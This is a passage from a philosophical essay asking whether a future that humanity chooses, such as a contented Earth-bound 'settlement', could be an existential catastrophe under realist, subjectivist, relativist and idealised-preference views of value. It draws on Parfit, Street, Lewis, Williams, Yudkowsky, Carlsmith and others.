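We could repair the argument by strengthening its third premise. If everyone who ever lives could be wrong about a future, however long and well they reflected, then its goodness would be independent of anyone's attitudes. But we would then also have to strengthen the first premise to the claim that a future can be an existential catastrophe even if nobody, at any time and after any amount of reflection, would object to it. None of Bostrom's or Ord's examples requires this. Ord's examples include a world that commits itself forever to a single fundamentalist religion, but he objects to that world himself and expects most of his readers to object too.

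What realism adds, then, is the possibility of a verdict that nobody would ever share. Suppose that no one can find any fault with the chosen settlement. The settlers are happy with it, as are their descendants. We would be too, if we thought about it for long enough. A realist can still hold that it is a catastrophe. A subjectivist cannot, because there are no attitudes left that could make the claim true. (Some expressivists think that they can say what the realist says here, though they explain it differently.)

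Whether this possibility is an advantage depends on how we think about cases beyond our understanding. If a library burned down, a dog would see nothing to regret, however long it thought about the matter. A realist may suspect that there are values we cannot recognize, just as the dog cannot recognize the value of literature, and that a contented humanity could lose them without noticing. An anti-realist can reply that the fire is a loss because people care about books. If no being would ever mind something, she may not consider it a loss at all.

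The case in which nobody ever objects to the settlement makes little difference to the verdicts people actually reach, because anyone who sincerely calls the settlement a catastrophe already objects to it. It matters more for how confident we should be. A realist who has reflected as carefully as possible and found nothing wrong with a future must still accept that she and everyone else might be mistaken.

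Some people also want more from value than a list of correct verdicts. In *No Point of View Except Ours?*, Elson believes that nothing matters and says he is quite upset about it. He argues that without an objective point of view we lose the promise of "luck-immune guidance and categorical importance". If our attitudes set the standard, it is partly luck that we favour inquiry over comfort. The settlers, with a different history, have different attitudes. Realism offers a standard that would guide both groups correctly, whatever their histories led them to want.

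### Parfit and Street

Parfit thought that much more depended on realism. In *On What Matters* (2011), he writes that normativity "is either an illusion, or involves irreducibly normative facts". Normative facts are facts about what we ought, or have reason, to do, want or believe. They are irreducible if we cannot restate them as facts about the natural world, including facts about what people want. An example would be that we have a reason not to cause someone agony, whatever we want. According to the review of the book in The New York Review of Books, Parfit believed that if there are no objective reasons or values, nothing can truly matter, however much we care about it.

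Parfit wrote that if normative truths turned out to be reducible, he and two earlier moral philosophers, Henry Sidgwick and W. D. Ross, "would have wasted much of our lives". By the same reasoning, if there were no irreducibly normative truths, it would not matter whether humanity died out, and the word "desirable" in a definition of existential catastrophe would refer to nothing.

This claim is stronger than the third premise of the argument about "desirable", because it also applies to many realist views. McDonald (2018), in a review of *Does Anything Really Matter?*, describes Parfit's dilemma as a choice between non-naturalism, on which there are objective moral facts beyond the natural ones, and the view that nothing truly matters. On this account, nothing would truly matter if naturalist realism were true, just as if anti-realism were true. Most respondents to the PhilPapers Survey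 did not endorse non-naturalism, which is the only kind of theory on which anything matters if Parfit was right.

Parfit argued that naturalist theories make moral claims trivial. Suppose a naturalist believes that being right and maximising happiness are the same property. The claim that whatever maximises happiness is right seems important and controversial. But if there is only one property, Parfit argued, we learn from the claim only that what maximises happiness maximises happiness.

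Peter Railton, a naturalist, replies in Singer's volume that a concept can specify a role. The concept of heat, for instance, picks out whatever melts solids, turns liquids into gases and causes certain sensations. Physicists took a long time to find out what does all this, and the answer was not trivial. The concept of what we have most reason to do also has a role, which is to guide deliberation, and learning which natural property fills that role would be just as informative. A naturalist could treat "desirable future" in the same way. Sepielli thinks the contributors' widespread rejection of Parfit's triviality argument reflects the consensus in the discipline, although he regrets that none of them tried to present the argument more sympathetically.

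Street's reply is more directly relevant to anti-realists. In "Nothing 'Really' Matters, but That's Not What Matters" (2017), also in Singer's volume, she distinguishes whether there are normative reasons from whether there are "robustly" attitude-independent ones, two questions she thinks Parfit conflated. As McDonald explains, Street thinks we all understand what a reason is without committing ourselves to the robust kind. She accepts reasons that depend on a person's normative attitudes together with the non-normative facts, and thinks these are enough for some things to matter.

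On Street's view, someone who cares about future generations can have a reason to prevent a nuclear war, and that reason depends on what she values and what the war would do. It would be absurd to tell her that the war does not matter because her reason is not robust. Parfit could respond that Street has shown only that the war matters *to* this person, when he was asking whether it matters. But then he needs an argument that only robust reasons are reasons. That claim is Kahane's second premise, and Street's distinction shows that Parfit cannot establish it just by pointing out that there are reasons.

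In *What Matters about Meta-ethics?*, Schroeder challenges Parfit's claim about his wasted life with an argument that does not mention metaethics. He argues that Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* is one of the past century's most important contributions to progress in ethics, and that such progress is among the things that matter most. No life that makes such a contribution has been wasted, so Parfit's was not. Schroeder concedes that some metaethical theories would undermine a premise. If moral claims were mere outbursts of feeling, as some philosophers of the 1930s believed, nothing would be worth calling progress in ethics. If an error theory of all value were true, nothing would matter. But other theories, including Schroeder's own, are compatible with every premise. He thinks that what it is for something to matter can ultimately be explained in non-normative terms, but he would give up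 that explanation before giving up the claim that some things matter.

A similar argument applies to existential catastrophe. The future could contain a great deal of happiness, love and discovery. These things matter, and human extinction would prevent them, so it would be a terrible loss. Metaethics is relevant only if some theory gives us reason to deny that these things matter. Schroeder's own theory is a form of realism, so his example shows at most that mattering need not be irreducible. We need a reply like Street's to show that mattering can also depend on attitudes.

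There may also be more than two options. Sepielli reports Larry Temkin's argument that many kinds of value lie between the robust kind Parfit wanted and a weak kind that hardly differs from nihilism. Values might depend on minds, for example, yet still be strong. If almost every person who thought carefully about a permanent tyranny would reject it, the standard for judging it bad would depend on human attitudes but would hardly be a matter of personal taste.

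Street's further objection to realism concerns how we could know what is valuable. Natural selection influenced our evaluative attitudes by favouring those that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. If the truth about value is independent of all attitudes, we need to explain why selection would have led us towards it. Suppose people are restless because restless bands found more food. We might then dislike the settlement for reasons unrelated to its value, and a realist would have to explain why this dislike is evidence that the settlement is bad.

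Parfit's answer relied on evaluative beliefs that evolution had also influenced. Street considers this unacceptable because the reliability of those beliefs is in question. Richard Chappell, another contributor to Singer's volume, thinks realists should reject her demand and appeal to all their beliefs, including those about value. Sepielli is not fully persuaded. He points out that we do seem able to explain why our perception of ordinary objects is reliable, and would be less confident in it if we could not.

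If Parfit's dilemma is sound and there are no irreducibly normative truths, then nothing matters. Kahane points out that it then cannot be bad that nothing matters, and nobody has a reason to be upset about it. Nobody would have a reason to stop protecting humanity's future, or a reason to continue. Kahane thinks that people who really came to believe this would probably lose many of their concerns. The belief could therefore lead them to do much less to prevent extinction, even though it gave them no reason to do less.

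### Two separate disagreements

Even if realism is true, we need a first-order view about what makes a future good before we can tell whether the chosen settlement is a catastrophe. That view will include a theory of well-being, an account of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Some people think it is enough for her to be content, or for her desires to be satisfied. Others think a good life also needs things like knowledge, achievement or freedom, even if the person doesn't miss them.

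Both realists and anti-realists can take either side. In the table below, "enough" means that a future in which everyone is content, or has what they want, is nearly as valuable as any future with the same number of people could be.

| | Contentment or satisfied desire is enough | It is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Realist** | Not a catastrophe. A contented life is a good life, and this is true whatever anyone thinks. | A catastrophe. A life without inquiry or ambition lacks most of what is good, and this is true whatever anyone thinks. |
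| **Anti-realist** | Not a catastrophe. She favours any future whose inhabitants are content, and thinks that no further fact makes her right. | A catastrophe. She opposes a future without inquiry or ambition even for people who don't miss them, and thinks that no further fact makes her right. |

The verdict differs between the columns but not between the rows. Two people in the same column who disagree about metaethics can plan for the future together without ever discovering their disagreement, but two realists in different columns disagree about whether the settlement would be one of the worst things that could happen.

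Parfit's work illustrates how little moral realism determines about what is valuable. He writes that well-being consists "at least in part in being happy, and avoiding suffering", which leaves open what else it might include. According to the New York Review, he primarily discusses happiness and the absence of suffering as what ultimately matters. The settlement offers plenty of both. Ross, who was also a realist, thought that knowledge, virtue and pleasure were all good in themselves, so he would have had more reason to object to the settlement.

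A person can also despise contentment without having a settled metaethics. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, Friedrich Nietzsche describes the "last men", who claim to have invented happiness and no longer strive for anything. He plainly regards them as a disaster. Yet according to McDonald, Andrew Huddleston argues in Singer's volume that Nietzsche's texts do not clearly set out a detailed metaethical position.

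The condition about the number of people matters because a theory of well-being doesn't fully determine how good a future is. The settlement rules out expansion as well as ambition. Bostrom estimates that the accessible universe could support at least 10<sup>34</sup> years of human life, counting only biological humans. By his figures, an Earth-bound future would contain only about 10<sup>18</sup> years, if each person lived for a century. Someone who thinks that only contentment makes a life good, but that twice as many contented lives are twice as good, could therefore conclude that the settlement gives up nearly all the value the future could have had, simply because so few people would live in it. This too is a first-order judgement that a realist or an anti-realist could make.

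One kind of anti-realist cannot freely choose a column. Suppose a subjectivist thinks that a future is good or bad because of the attitudes of the people who choose it. The settlers approve of the settlement, so she has to call it good, even if she values discovery above everything else and would hate to live there.

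## If value depends on what people want, can a future they chose be a catastrophe?

A future that people chose can still be a catastrophe if a subjectivist judges it by what somebody else values. David Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, starts from the rough idea that values are what we are disposed to value, and asks who "we" are. His own definition refers to what we would value under ideal conditions, while simpler theories use the attitudes people actually have, however hasty or confused.

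### Whose attitudes count?

A subjectivist could count the attitudes of the person judging, the choosers at the time of the choice, the people who later live with the result, or everyone who ever lives. A relativist has the same four options if she thinks the standard is whatever some person or group accepts.

The table shows whether the settlement and its two variants are existential catastrophes under each option. We assume that anyone who objects to a future thinks humanity has lost most of what it could have had, since mild regret would not be enough to make it a catastrophe.

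| Whose attitudes count | Chosen settlement | Variant A: later generations regret it | Variant B: everyone agrees to have no more children |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker's | Yes, if she values discovery enough | Yes, if she values discovery enough or minds the regret enough | Yes, if she wants humanity to continue |
| The choosers', at the time | No | No, unless what they wanted was contented descendants | No |
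| The later inhabitants' | No | Yes | No answer |
| Those of everyone who ever lives | No, if it lasts long enough | Yes, if the regret lasts long enough | Depends on what earlier people wanted |

**The speaker.** A speaker who values discovery above everything else can condemn the settlement even though nobody in it misses discovery. A speaker who cares only about contentment will accept the original settlement but may well object to variant A, where the contentment runs out. Variant B has neither contentment nor discovery once the last person has died. Most people would probably call that a catastrophe, but a supporter of voluntary human extinction would not.

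**The choosers** approve of the original settlement and of variant B by stipulation. In variant A, they approved of the arrangement without expecting anyone to regret it, so the verdict depends on why they wanted it. If they wanted it for their descendants' sake, they did not get what they wanted. If they wanted it regardless of how their descendants felt, it is not a catastrophe by their standard.

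The later inhabitants are content in the original case and regretful in variant A, but in variant B there are none. It is therefore trivially true of variant B both that every later inhabitant approves and that every later inhabitant disapproves. If a lack of complaints proved success, leaving nobody who could complain would be a sure way to avoid a catastrophe.

**Everyone who ever lives.** The simplest way to combine the attitudes of everyone who ever lives is to count how many people are for and against. Suppose 100 billion people live before the settlement and would all have hated it, while ten billion people who like it are born into it every century. After a thousand years the two groups are equal, and from then on those who like it are the majority. In variant A, a long enough period of regret produces a majority against. In variant B, everyone alive at the time is in favour, so the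 result depends on the attitudes of the dead. Many of them hoped for grandchildren, but few can have had any opinion about whether humanity should go on for ever.

Counting everyone is also a problem because the decision affects who will exist to be counted. Suppose a trillion contented people will live if humanity settles, a trillion explorers will live if it doesn't, and either group would be glad of the choice humanity made. A large majority of all the people who ever live will then approve of whichever choice humanity makes, so the standard cannot help anyone decide.

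Choosing among the four options without making a moral judgement is also hard. Someone might count the choosers because people ought to decide their own future, or the later inhabitants because they have to live with the result. Both are moral reasons. If a subjectivist finds one of them persuasive, her theory implies that its force depends on somebody's attitudes, most obviously her own. Her attitudes as the speaker would then influence the verdict whichever option she picked. She could reply that her option is part of what "good" means, but then people who prefer another option would be misusing an ordinary English word, which is hard to believe.

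The definitions that appeal to attitudes do not specify whose attitudes count. Bostrom's 2002 paper refers to the victims' aspirations, which suggests the people who choose the future or those who live in it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition uses "we", which suggests the speaker and people like her.

### Does value change when attitudes change?

Suppose the choosers in variant A foresee the regret and put a drug in the water that keeps later generations content. The drug doesn't increase inquiry or ambition, but nobody minds. If those generations' attitudes determine what counts as an existential catastrophe, the drug has prevented one. By the same reasoning, a tyrant who could make his subjects content with their oppression would have no need to free them.

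The trouble comes from judging each future by the attitudes people would have in it. A subjectivist can avoid this by judging every possible future by the attitudes we actually have now, which philosophers call rigidification. We now value things such as discovery and friendship, so the subjectivist asks how much of them each future contains. Our present attitudes stay the same even if the drug changes what later people want. The drugged settlement is therefore at least as bad as the undrugged one, except for whatever weight we give to sparing people regret.

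Rigidification also helps a subjectivist avoid an awkward claim about the past. She might otherwise have to say that slavery would have been fine if everyone, including the slaves, had approved of it. Instead, she can say that it would still have been terrible, because we, as we actually are, disapprove of slavery even in that imaginary case.

However, the people in the settlement can do the same thing. When they say "what we actually want now", the phrase refers to their attitudes. They can say that if their ancestors had chosen expansion instead, trillions of people would have spent their lives striving for things they did not need, and that this would have been a catastrophe even if all those people had loved striving. A thirteenth-century inquisitor could have fixed the standard to his own attitudes and condemned today's religious freedom, however much people now like it. Rigidification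 lets each generation condemn the others, but it gives no reason to think any one of them has the right standard.

Lewis seems to have felt some of this discomfort. He writes that his theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, "but it comes too close for comfort."

The bias towards the present may do less harm than this suggests, because our present attitudes can include a wish for later people to live by their own values. Parents often want their daughter to choose her own career, even one they would never choose themselves. Someone who felt this way about the distant future would object to the settlement mainly because it is irreversible, and less because its inhabitants lack ambition. She would also want to know whether they had become content by themselves or because of something in the water supply.

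Even with this wish included, the standard rules out the possibility that we are all disposed to value the wrong things. Lewis accepts this. In a passage quoted in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value* (Svavarsdóttir 2020), he writes that when we investigate values, we ignore any alleged possibility that they differ from what we are disposed to value, and that his theory explains why we do so, since "no such possibility exists."

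Svavarsdóttir doubts that we ignore it. For example, a person may care about having extremely clean and tidy surroundings while doubting that this has much value. She expects Lewis to ask for a detailed story of how some specific thing could be a value without our being disposed to value it, or how we could be disposed to value something that is not a value. She suggests that theology can supply such a story. She concludes that Lewis has not successfully defended his theory as an analysis of our ordinary concept of value, though it might be defensible as a proposal to change that concept.

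To define existential catastrophe, it may be enough to propose a meaning for "value". People who want to compare risks could agree to use the word for what they are disposed to value, whatever it means elsewhere. They would have to accept that people with other dispositions could use the same definition and disagree with them about which futures are catastrophes.

### Do the critic and the settler disagree?

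Suppose a critic calls the settlement a catastrophe and a settler says it isn't. If each is talking about her own standard, both are telling the truth, and it is not clear that they are contradicting each other. Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, gives the example of one person who says "I live in Colorado" and another who says "I do not live in Colorado". They don't disagree, because "I" refers to a different person each time. Indexical relativism holds that moral words work like "I" in this respect. But when one person says that withdrawing from a war is wrong and another says it is not, they do seem to disagree, and Dreier treats this as a fact that any theory has to explain. This objection to indexical relativism goes back at least to G. E. Moore in 1912.

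The critic and the settler might not be contradicting each other, but only if each speaker's own attitudes set the standard. If the choosers' attitudes set the standard for everyone, the two are talking about the same thing, and the critic is wrong. Using the speaker's attitudes therefore makes it easiest for outsiders to condemn the settlement, but it also makes it unclear whether they are contradicting its defenders.

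One solution is that people in a conversation are talking about a standard they share or are trying to establish. MacFarlane (2006) argues in *Relativism and Disagreement* that this explains too little. When he was ten, he said that fish sticks were delicious, and now he says they are not. He seems to disagree with his younger self, although the two are not in a conversation. The critic may be in a similar position, since she could live centuries before anyone in the settlement.

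MacFarlane discusses taste, humour and probability rather than ethics, but his own solution could also apply to the settlement. On this approach, the critic accepts a claim that the settler rejects, and that claim is true relative to some standards and false relative to others. He points out that this alone does not amount to disagreement. For example, the claim that Joe is sitting can be understood as true at some times and false at others. If you accept it at two o'clock and I reject it at three, we may both be right, because Joe may have stood up.

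MacFarlane therefore adds a rule that whoever assesses such claims applies her own standard to all of them, including those made by people who do not share it. By the critic's standard, her own claim is accurate and the settler's is not, and the settler's standard gives the opposite result. A third person would apply her own standard to both. Since nobody can consistently regard both claims as accurate, the critic and the settler disagree.

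In practice, he says, this means that a person who asserts something commits herself to defending it. Others may challenge her if they have good grounds, by their own standards, for thinking the claim inaccurate. She can respond by showing that it is accurate by her own standards. The argument can go on until somebody's attitudes change or the participants get bored.

MacFarlane suggests that the purpose of such arguments is to encourage people to bring their standards closer together, since they find controversy uncomfortable. This would make sense of the fifty years of debate before the settlement, when people with different standards had to agree on a single future.

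Dreier thinks that such rules do not yet explain why the participants disagree. He imagines a game in which someone with a headache may assert "It is throbby in here", and anyone without a headache may challenge the assertion. The players could follow MacFarlane's rules perfectly without disagreeing about anything, since one has a headache, the other doesn't, and they both know it. The rules produce a real argument only if the players' states of mind can conflict.

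Dreier gives a counterexample to the idea that two moral attitudes conflict when people who act on them get in each other's way. The idea fits some cases. If you think we should spend our money on saving whales and I think we should spend it on something else, each of us succeeds at the other's expense. But suppose we both have headaches and there is one dose of painkiller left. You think people ought to endure pain without drugs, and I think they ought to take them. We disagree, but we don't get in each other's way, because I take the painkiller and you are happy to go without. If you came to share my view, we would agree, but we would both want the only dose.

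Dreier's tentative answer is that two attitudes disagree if one person could not coherently hold both. Preferences, unlike mere desires, have to be coherent. Someone can want to give a speech and also dread it, but she can't coherently prefer taking the last dumpling to leaving it, prefer being polite to being rude, and know that taking the dumpling is rude. If moral claims express preferences, or something like them, then I disagree with you when I could not adopt your preference without changing my mind. Dreier thinks that even an indexical relativist could say this, since the disagreement would lie in the attitudes behind the two assertions and not in their content.

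One might object that this makes disagreement too easy. If I like soup for lunch and you like salad, I could not adopt your preference and keep mine, but we are hardly arguing. Those preferences are about different lunches, though, whereas the critic's and the settler's are about the same future. Humanity either settles or does not, and nobody can coherently prefer each outcome to the other. This remains true after the settlement has become irreversible and arguing can no longer change the outcome.

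Dreier is cautious about his proposal. He has no satisfying explanation of why preferences must be coherent. He also warns that our ordinary idea of disagreement may assume a distinction between claims that state real propositions and claims that only express attitudes or outlooks. If it does, relativists can't use that idea to defend their theory.

### May anyone judge the settlers' choice?

Someone might object that if there are no objective values, then nobody, including the critic, may judge what the settlers chose. This objection is different from the worry that the critic's judgement doesn't contradict the settler's.

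Bernard Williams attacks an argument of this sort in *Interlude*, a chapter of his 1972 book *Morality*. He attributes three claims to what he calls vulgar relativism: "right" can only mean "right for a given society"; a practice is right for a society if it has a useful function there; and it is therefore wrong for people in one society to condemn or interfere with the values of another. Williams points out that the third claim is meant to apply to people in every society, so it uses "wrong" in a sense that the first rules out. The relativist can consistently say only that non-interference is right for her own society, and this may well be false.

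The argument about the settlers contains the same mistake. "Nobody may judge" is itself a moral claim, so if there are no objective moral truths, it isn't objectively true. If moral claims are true only relative to a standard, judging the settlers is wrong by some standards and permissible by others. Williams thinks that if societies can disagree deeply about morality, they can also disagree about how to regard outsiders. It would be strange if a theory on which people's values differ so much required everyone to value tolerance.

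The second claim also protects the settlers less than it might appear to. They could say that a lack of inquiry is right for them because their society could not survive inquiry. Williams asks what "society" means in such arguments. If we define a society partly by its values, it is trivially true that the society survives only as long as it keeps them. If we mean the people and their descendants, the claim is often false. He gives the example of Welsh nationalists who suggest that forgetting the Welsh language would be lethal to Welsh people. A settler who took up astronomy might end the settlement in the first sense, but she and her children would survive.

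A more careful subjectivist could refuse to condemn the settlers because she herself values tolerance. Williams's argument does not count against her, because she isn't trying to derive tolerance from subjectivism. Her view is a first-order judgement that a realist could share. But if a critic values discovery more than tolerance, she can't claim that subjectivism proves him wrong.

### Who may prevent it?

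Judging a choice is different from overruling it. The claim that nobody may judge their choice sounds more plausible if "judge" means "overrule". People may think the critic shouldn't call the settlement a catastrophe because they suspect she will try to stop it next. But a doctor may be certain that a patient who refuses a blood transfusion is making a terrible mistake, and still have no right to force one on him.

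Williams discusses a case that separates them in the other direction. When Hernán Cortés's men came upon the Aztecs' sacrificial temples, they were horrified. Williams grants that the Spaniards may have had no right to be in Mexico, but says it is a further question what follows from that. Trespassing does not oblige a burglar to stand by if he finds the owner of the house trying to murder somebody. That he has no right to be there does not settle whether he should intervene, just as the doctor's being right about the transfusion does not settle whether she may force it on her patient.

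Moral realists also need to distinguish how bad an outcome is from who may prevent it and by what means. A realist can believe that the settlement is objectively a catastrophe and still hold that people have an objective right to run their own affairs, even badly.

A strict consequentialist, who thinks the right action is always the one with the best results, has less room for such a right. If the settlement would destroy most of the value of the future, she may think almost anything is permissible to prevent it. She still has to consider how likely she is to be wrong and what her intervention would actually do. Williams notes that many people have interfered with other societies without understanding them, often with more brutality than they were trying to stop.

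It is also unclear who could intervene in the original settlement. Everyone alive agreed to it, so there is no dissenting minority to resist it or ask for help. An earlier generation could try to make such an agreement impossible, but any measure strong enough to bind everyone who came after them would also permanently close off part of the future, on the authority of people who would be dead by then. Someone who opposes the settlement because it can't be undone has the same reason to oppose such a measure. She could still leave written arguments against the settlement for the people who will debate it, which requires no special authority.

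The case for intervening is stronger in variant A, where the choosers impose a life on other people who come to regret it. We accept that the state may sometimes overrule parents to protect their children. In variant B, there are no descendants to protect, and preventing the outcome would mean forcing people to have children. Someone could call variant B an existential catastrophe and still think that nobody has the right to stop it in that way.

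## Does it help to ask what people would want after reflection?

A subjectivist can also judge the chosen settlement by what the settlers would want if they knew more and thought harder. If they would then have rejected it, they were all wrong by a standard that comes from their own minds. This is the main way an anti-realist can say that everyone made a mistake.

We often judge ordinary choices by what someone would want if they knew more. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would give him what he asked for but not the diamond he wants. He would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was.

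Fred's mistake is only about boxes. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) gives examples that are closer to mistakes about value. Betty feels passionately about a cause, but would reject the feeling if she realised it came from a wish to impress a friend. Denny knows that $10,000 would save several lives, but he is inclined to spend it on a grand piano. If he vividly imagined what saving those lives meant, he would give the money away. Denny isn't missing any fact, yet it seems natural to say that he doesn't see clearly what he is doing.

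### Four versions of the idea

David Lewis counts something as a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He takes valuing something to mean wanting to want it, so a smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes doesn't value them. Conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully and vividly as possible. To apply this to the settlement, people would have to imagine in detail what living there is like and what they would be missing. If they then craved the comfort but wished they cared only about discovery, discovery would be the value.

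Peter Railton thinks that what is good for you is what a fully informed version of you would want you to want. In one of his examples, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. This account separates what the informed self would enjoy from what she would recommend to her actual self. Someone who knew everything might find the settlement unbearably dull and still want its comforts for her less knowledgeable self. On moral questions, Railton counts everyone's interests equally, again assuming full information.

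Railton calls his view realist, because Lonnie needs clear fluids whatever he currently believes. It is not robust realism, since what makes the fluids good for Lonnie is that he would want them under certain conditions.

Michael Smith also appeals to what we would desire if we were fully informed and rational, but he thinks that calling something desirable implies that all fully rational people would want it in the same circumstances. He expects they would agree, because rational argument tends to bring people's desires together. If they wouldn't, nothing is desirable in this sense.

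Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should aim at humankind's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It counts only wishes on which people would largely agree, though a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might offset a weak, confused one held by 60%. It leaves people's options open where their future decisions are unpredictable.

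### What would the settlers have wanted?

We can apply Yudkowsky's conditions to the chosen settlement one at a time, starting with knowledge. Fifty years of open debate should have corrected any mistake that somebody was able to point out, but the settlers could not learn what nobody had discovered. Suppose they agreed partly because they thought further research would find little that anyone would care about. They would have had to do the research, not just debate it, to find out whether this was true.

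People might also not have thought for long enough. A settler might believe that parents should let their children choose their own way of life, and also that nobody's children should ever leave the settlement. Many people live with conflicts like this for decades. With more time or a quicker mind, she might have noticed the conflict and given up one of the beliefs.

The settlers may also have fallen short of their own ideals. Perhaps many of them wished they were braver and would admit that the settlement appealed to them because they were tired. Yudkowsky includes the condition of growing up together because people influence one another, and he does not want to know what a person would decide alone in a padded cell. The public debate partly met this condition, though it ended after two generations.

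If the settlers met all these conditions, they might conclude that humanity had given up most of what they cared about. The settlement would then be an existential catastrophe by their reflective standard. If they still approved of the settlement, it wouldn't be. Calling it a catastrophe is therefore a claim about what they would conclude under these conditions. That claim could be true even if the conditions never occur and nobody ever reaches that conclusion.

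Yudkowsky's version might count against the settlement even if we can't tell what the settlers would prefer instead. He requires much more agreement and predictability for extrapolated wishes to steer humanity into a narrow range of futures than to rule one out. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying all of it. The settlement commits humanity permanently to one narrow future. If a substantial minority of the settlers would clearly reject it on reflection, that might be enough to rule it out.

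Nobody can carry out the ideal process, but some evidence would help us estimate its result. If support for the settlement rose steadily as people learned more, further learning would probably not have reversed it. If the best-informed people were the last to agree, and did so mainly because they were tired of arguing, further learning might have changed the outcome. We could also ask whether groups that debated separately reached the same conclusion, and whether volunteers who had spent a year exploring still wanted to settle when they came back.

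Carlsmith considers a test for whether persuasion is legitimate. If an orator could have convinced the settlers of anything, his success in convincing them of one particular view is little evidence of what they would want on reflection. The test isn't decisive, because people also become attached to whatever town they grow up in, and we don't usually call that brainwashing.

In variant A, the later generations' regret is further evidence, since they know from experience what the choosers could only imagine. But they are different people, and the choosers might have been willing to accept what their descendants regret. In variant B, all the evidence has to come from before the end.

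Yudkowsky warns that in everyday life, people are bad at predicting what others would want and too willing to interfere "for their own good". If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend who wants to help him should stop there.

### Would everyone reach the same conclusion?

Reflection can remove false beliefs and contradictions, but someone could have very strange values without having either. Sharon Street discusses such people, whom she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). The title refers to a man Parfit imagined, who cares about his own pain like anyone else, except for pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, but he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday.

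*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports that Street distinguishes two interpretations of the case. On one, the man's preferences change at midnight and he regrets having arranged an agonising operation for Tuesday, so his earlier and later selves are in effect in conflict. Variant A has the same structure, with generations in place of days. On the other, his outlook is coherent, and Street thinks he would then be making no mistake by his own standard, however odd he seems to us. Similarly, a settler might learn everything about discovery and still not care about it.

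Parfit's man is imaginary, and real people might be alike enough to agree after reflection, but Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He quotes Scott Alexander's comparison of moral views to train lines around San Francisco, several of which share a stretch of track and then separate toward opposite sides of the map. On most moral views, stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good. Those views may differ completely on what to do with the whole future, which is what the settlers have to decide.

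Suppose the settlers reflect perfectly and still divide into two groups. Everyone agrees on the facts. The settlement would contain 10 units of happiness and no suffering, whereas expansion into space would contain 1,000 units of happiness and 20 of suffering. Both choices are irreversible and equally likely. One group thinks it takes one unit of happiness to make up for a unit of suffering, while the other thinks it takes 50.

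Both groups give extinction a value of 0. With α set to 0.5 in Greaves's formula, an event counts as an existential catastrophe only if it destroys more than half the value that extinction would. A negative loss in the table is a gain.

| | Suffering counts once | Suffering counts 50 times |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the settlement | 10 | 10 |
| Value of expansion | 980 | 0 |
| Expected value before the choice | 495 | 5 |
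| Loss needed for a catastrophe | more than 247.5 | more than 2.5 |
| Loss if humanity settles | 485 | −5 |
| Loss if humanity expands | −485 | 5 |

The settlement is an existential catastrophe only by the first group's standard, and expansion is one only by the second group's. Whatever humanity does, one group can correctly call the outcome a catastrophe by its own standard, and learning more would not change either group's mind.

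Lewis's theory allows each group to be right about its own values. Smith's implies that neither future is desirable, because fully rational people disagree, so it gives us no standard for calling either one a catastrophe. Railton's might produce a single verdict by counting everyone's interests equally, but we would still have to decide how to weigh an interest in avoiding suffering against an interest in happiness, which is what the groups disagree about. Yudkowsky's would presumably leave both options open for as long as possible.

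The numbers are invented, but the disagreement is plausible. Carlsmith points out that classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who give priority to preventing suffering, often think in similar ways and even belong to the same blogging communities. Yet if each group reshaped the universe according to its theory, the classical utilitarians would aim for bliss and the negative utilitarians would aim for nothingness.

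Even one person could arrive at different values depending on how she reflects. In his 2021 essay, Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would make her an egoist too. Whether egoism or altruism is right for her then depends on whether her ideal self has read the novel. After reading it, she would say that it had shown her something, but we would expect her to say the same if it had brainwashed her.

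The settlers could face the same problem. Those who lived in a trial settlement before going on an expedition might become too comfortable to enjoy exploring, while those who went on the expedition first might find comfort dull. Both groups would have had the same experiences, and neither order is obviously correct.

### How likely is convergence?

In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to bring it about. They think this convergence is far from guaranteed even if moral realism is true, though more likely than if it is false.

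If there are moral facts, people who reflect well have something to converge on. But the correct view might seem alien to most people, and they might be unwilling to act on it. Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs necessarily motivate people. If moral beliefs do, people may avoid learning truths that would move them to act against their own interests. If they don't, people could learn the truth and not act on it, just as many of us believe we ought to give more to charity but don't.

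If realism is false, there may be less of a gap between what people value and what morality requires, but there is also less reason to expect people to agree. On the simplest form of subjectivism, others get things right by your standard only if they converge on your present preferences, which is unlikely. A subjectivist might appeal instead to idealised preferences, the ones people would have after reflection. These would converge if there were one objectively correct way to reflect, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this is inconsistent with the suspicion of objective correctness that makes subjectivism attractive. If each person reflects in the way she prefers, people may well reach different conclusions.

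Ethics leaves many questions open. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. People also have to choose how to reflect, including how much weight to give their initial intuitions and how far to move from them. Without moral facts, it is hard to see why everyone would make the same choices.

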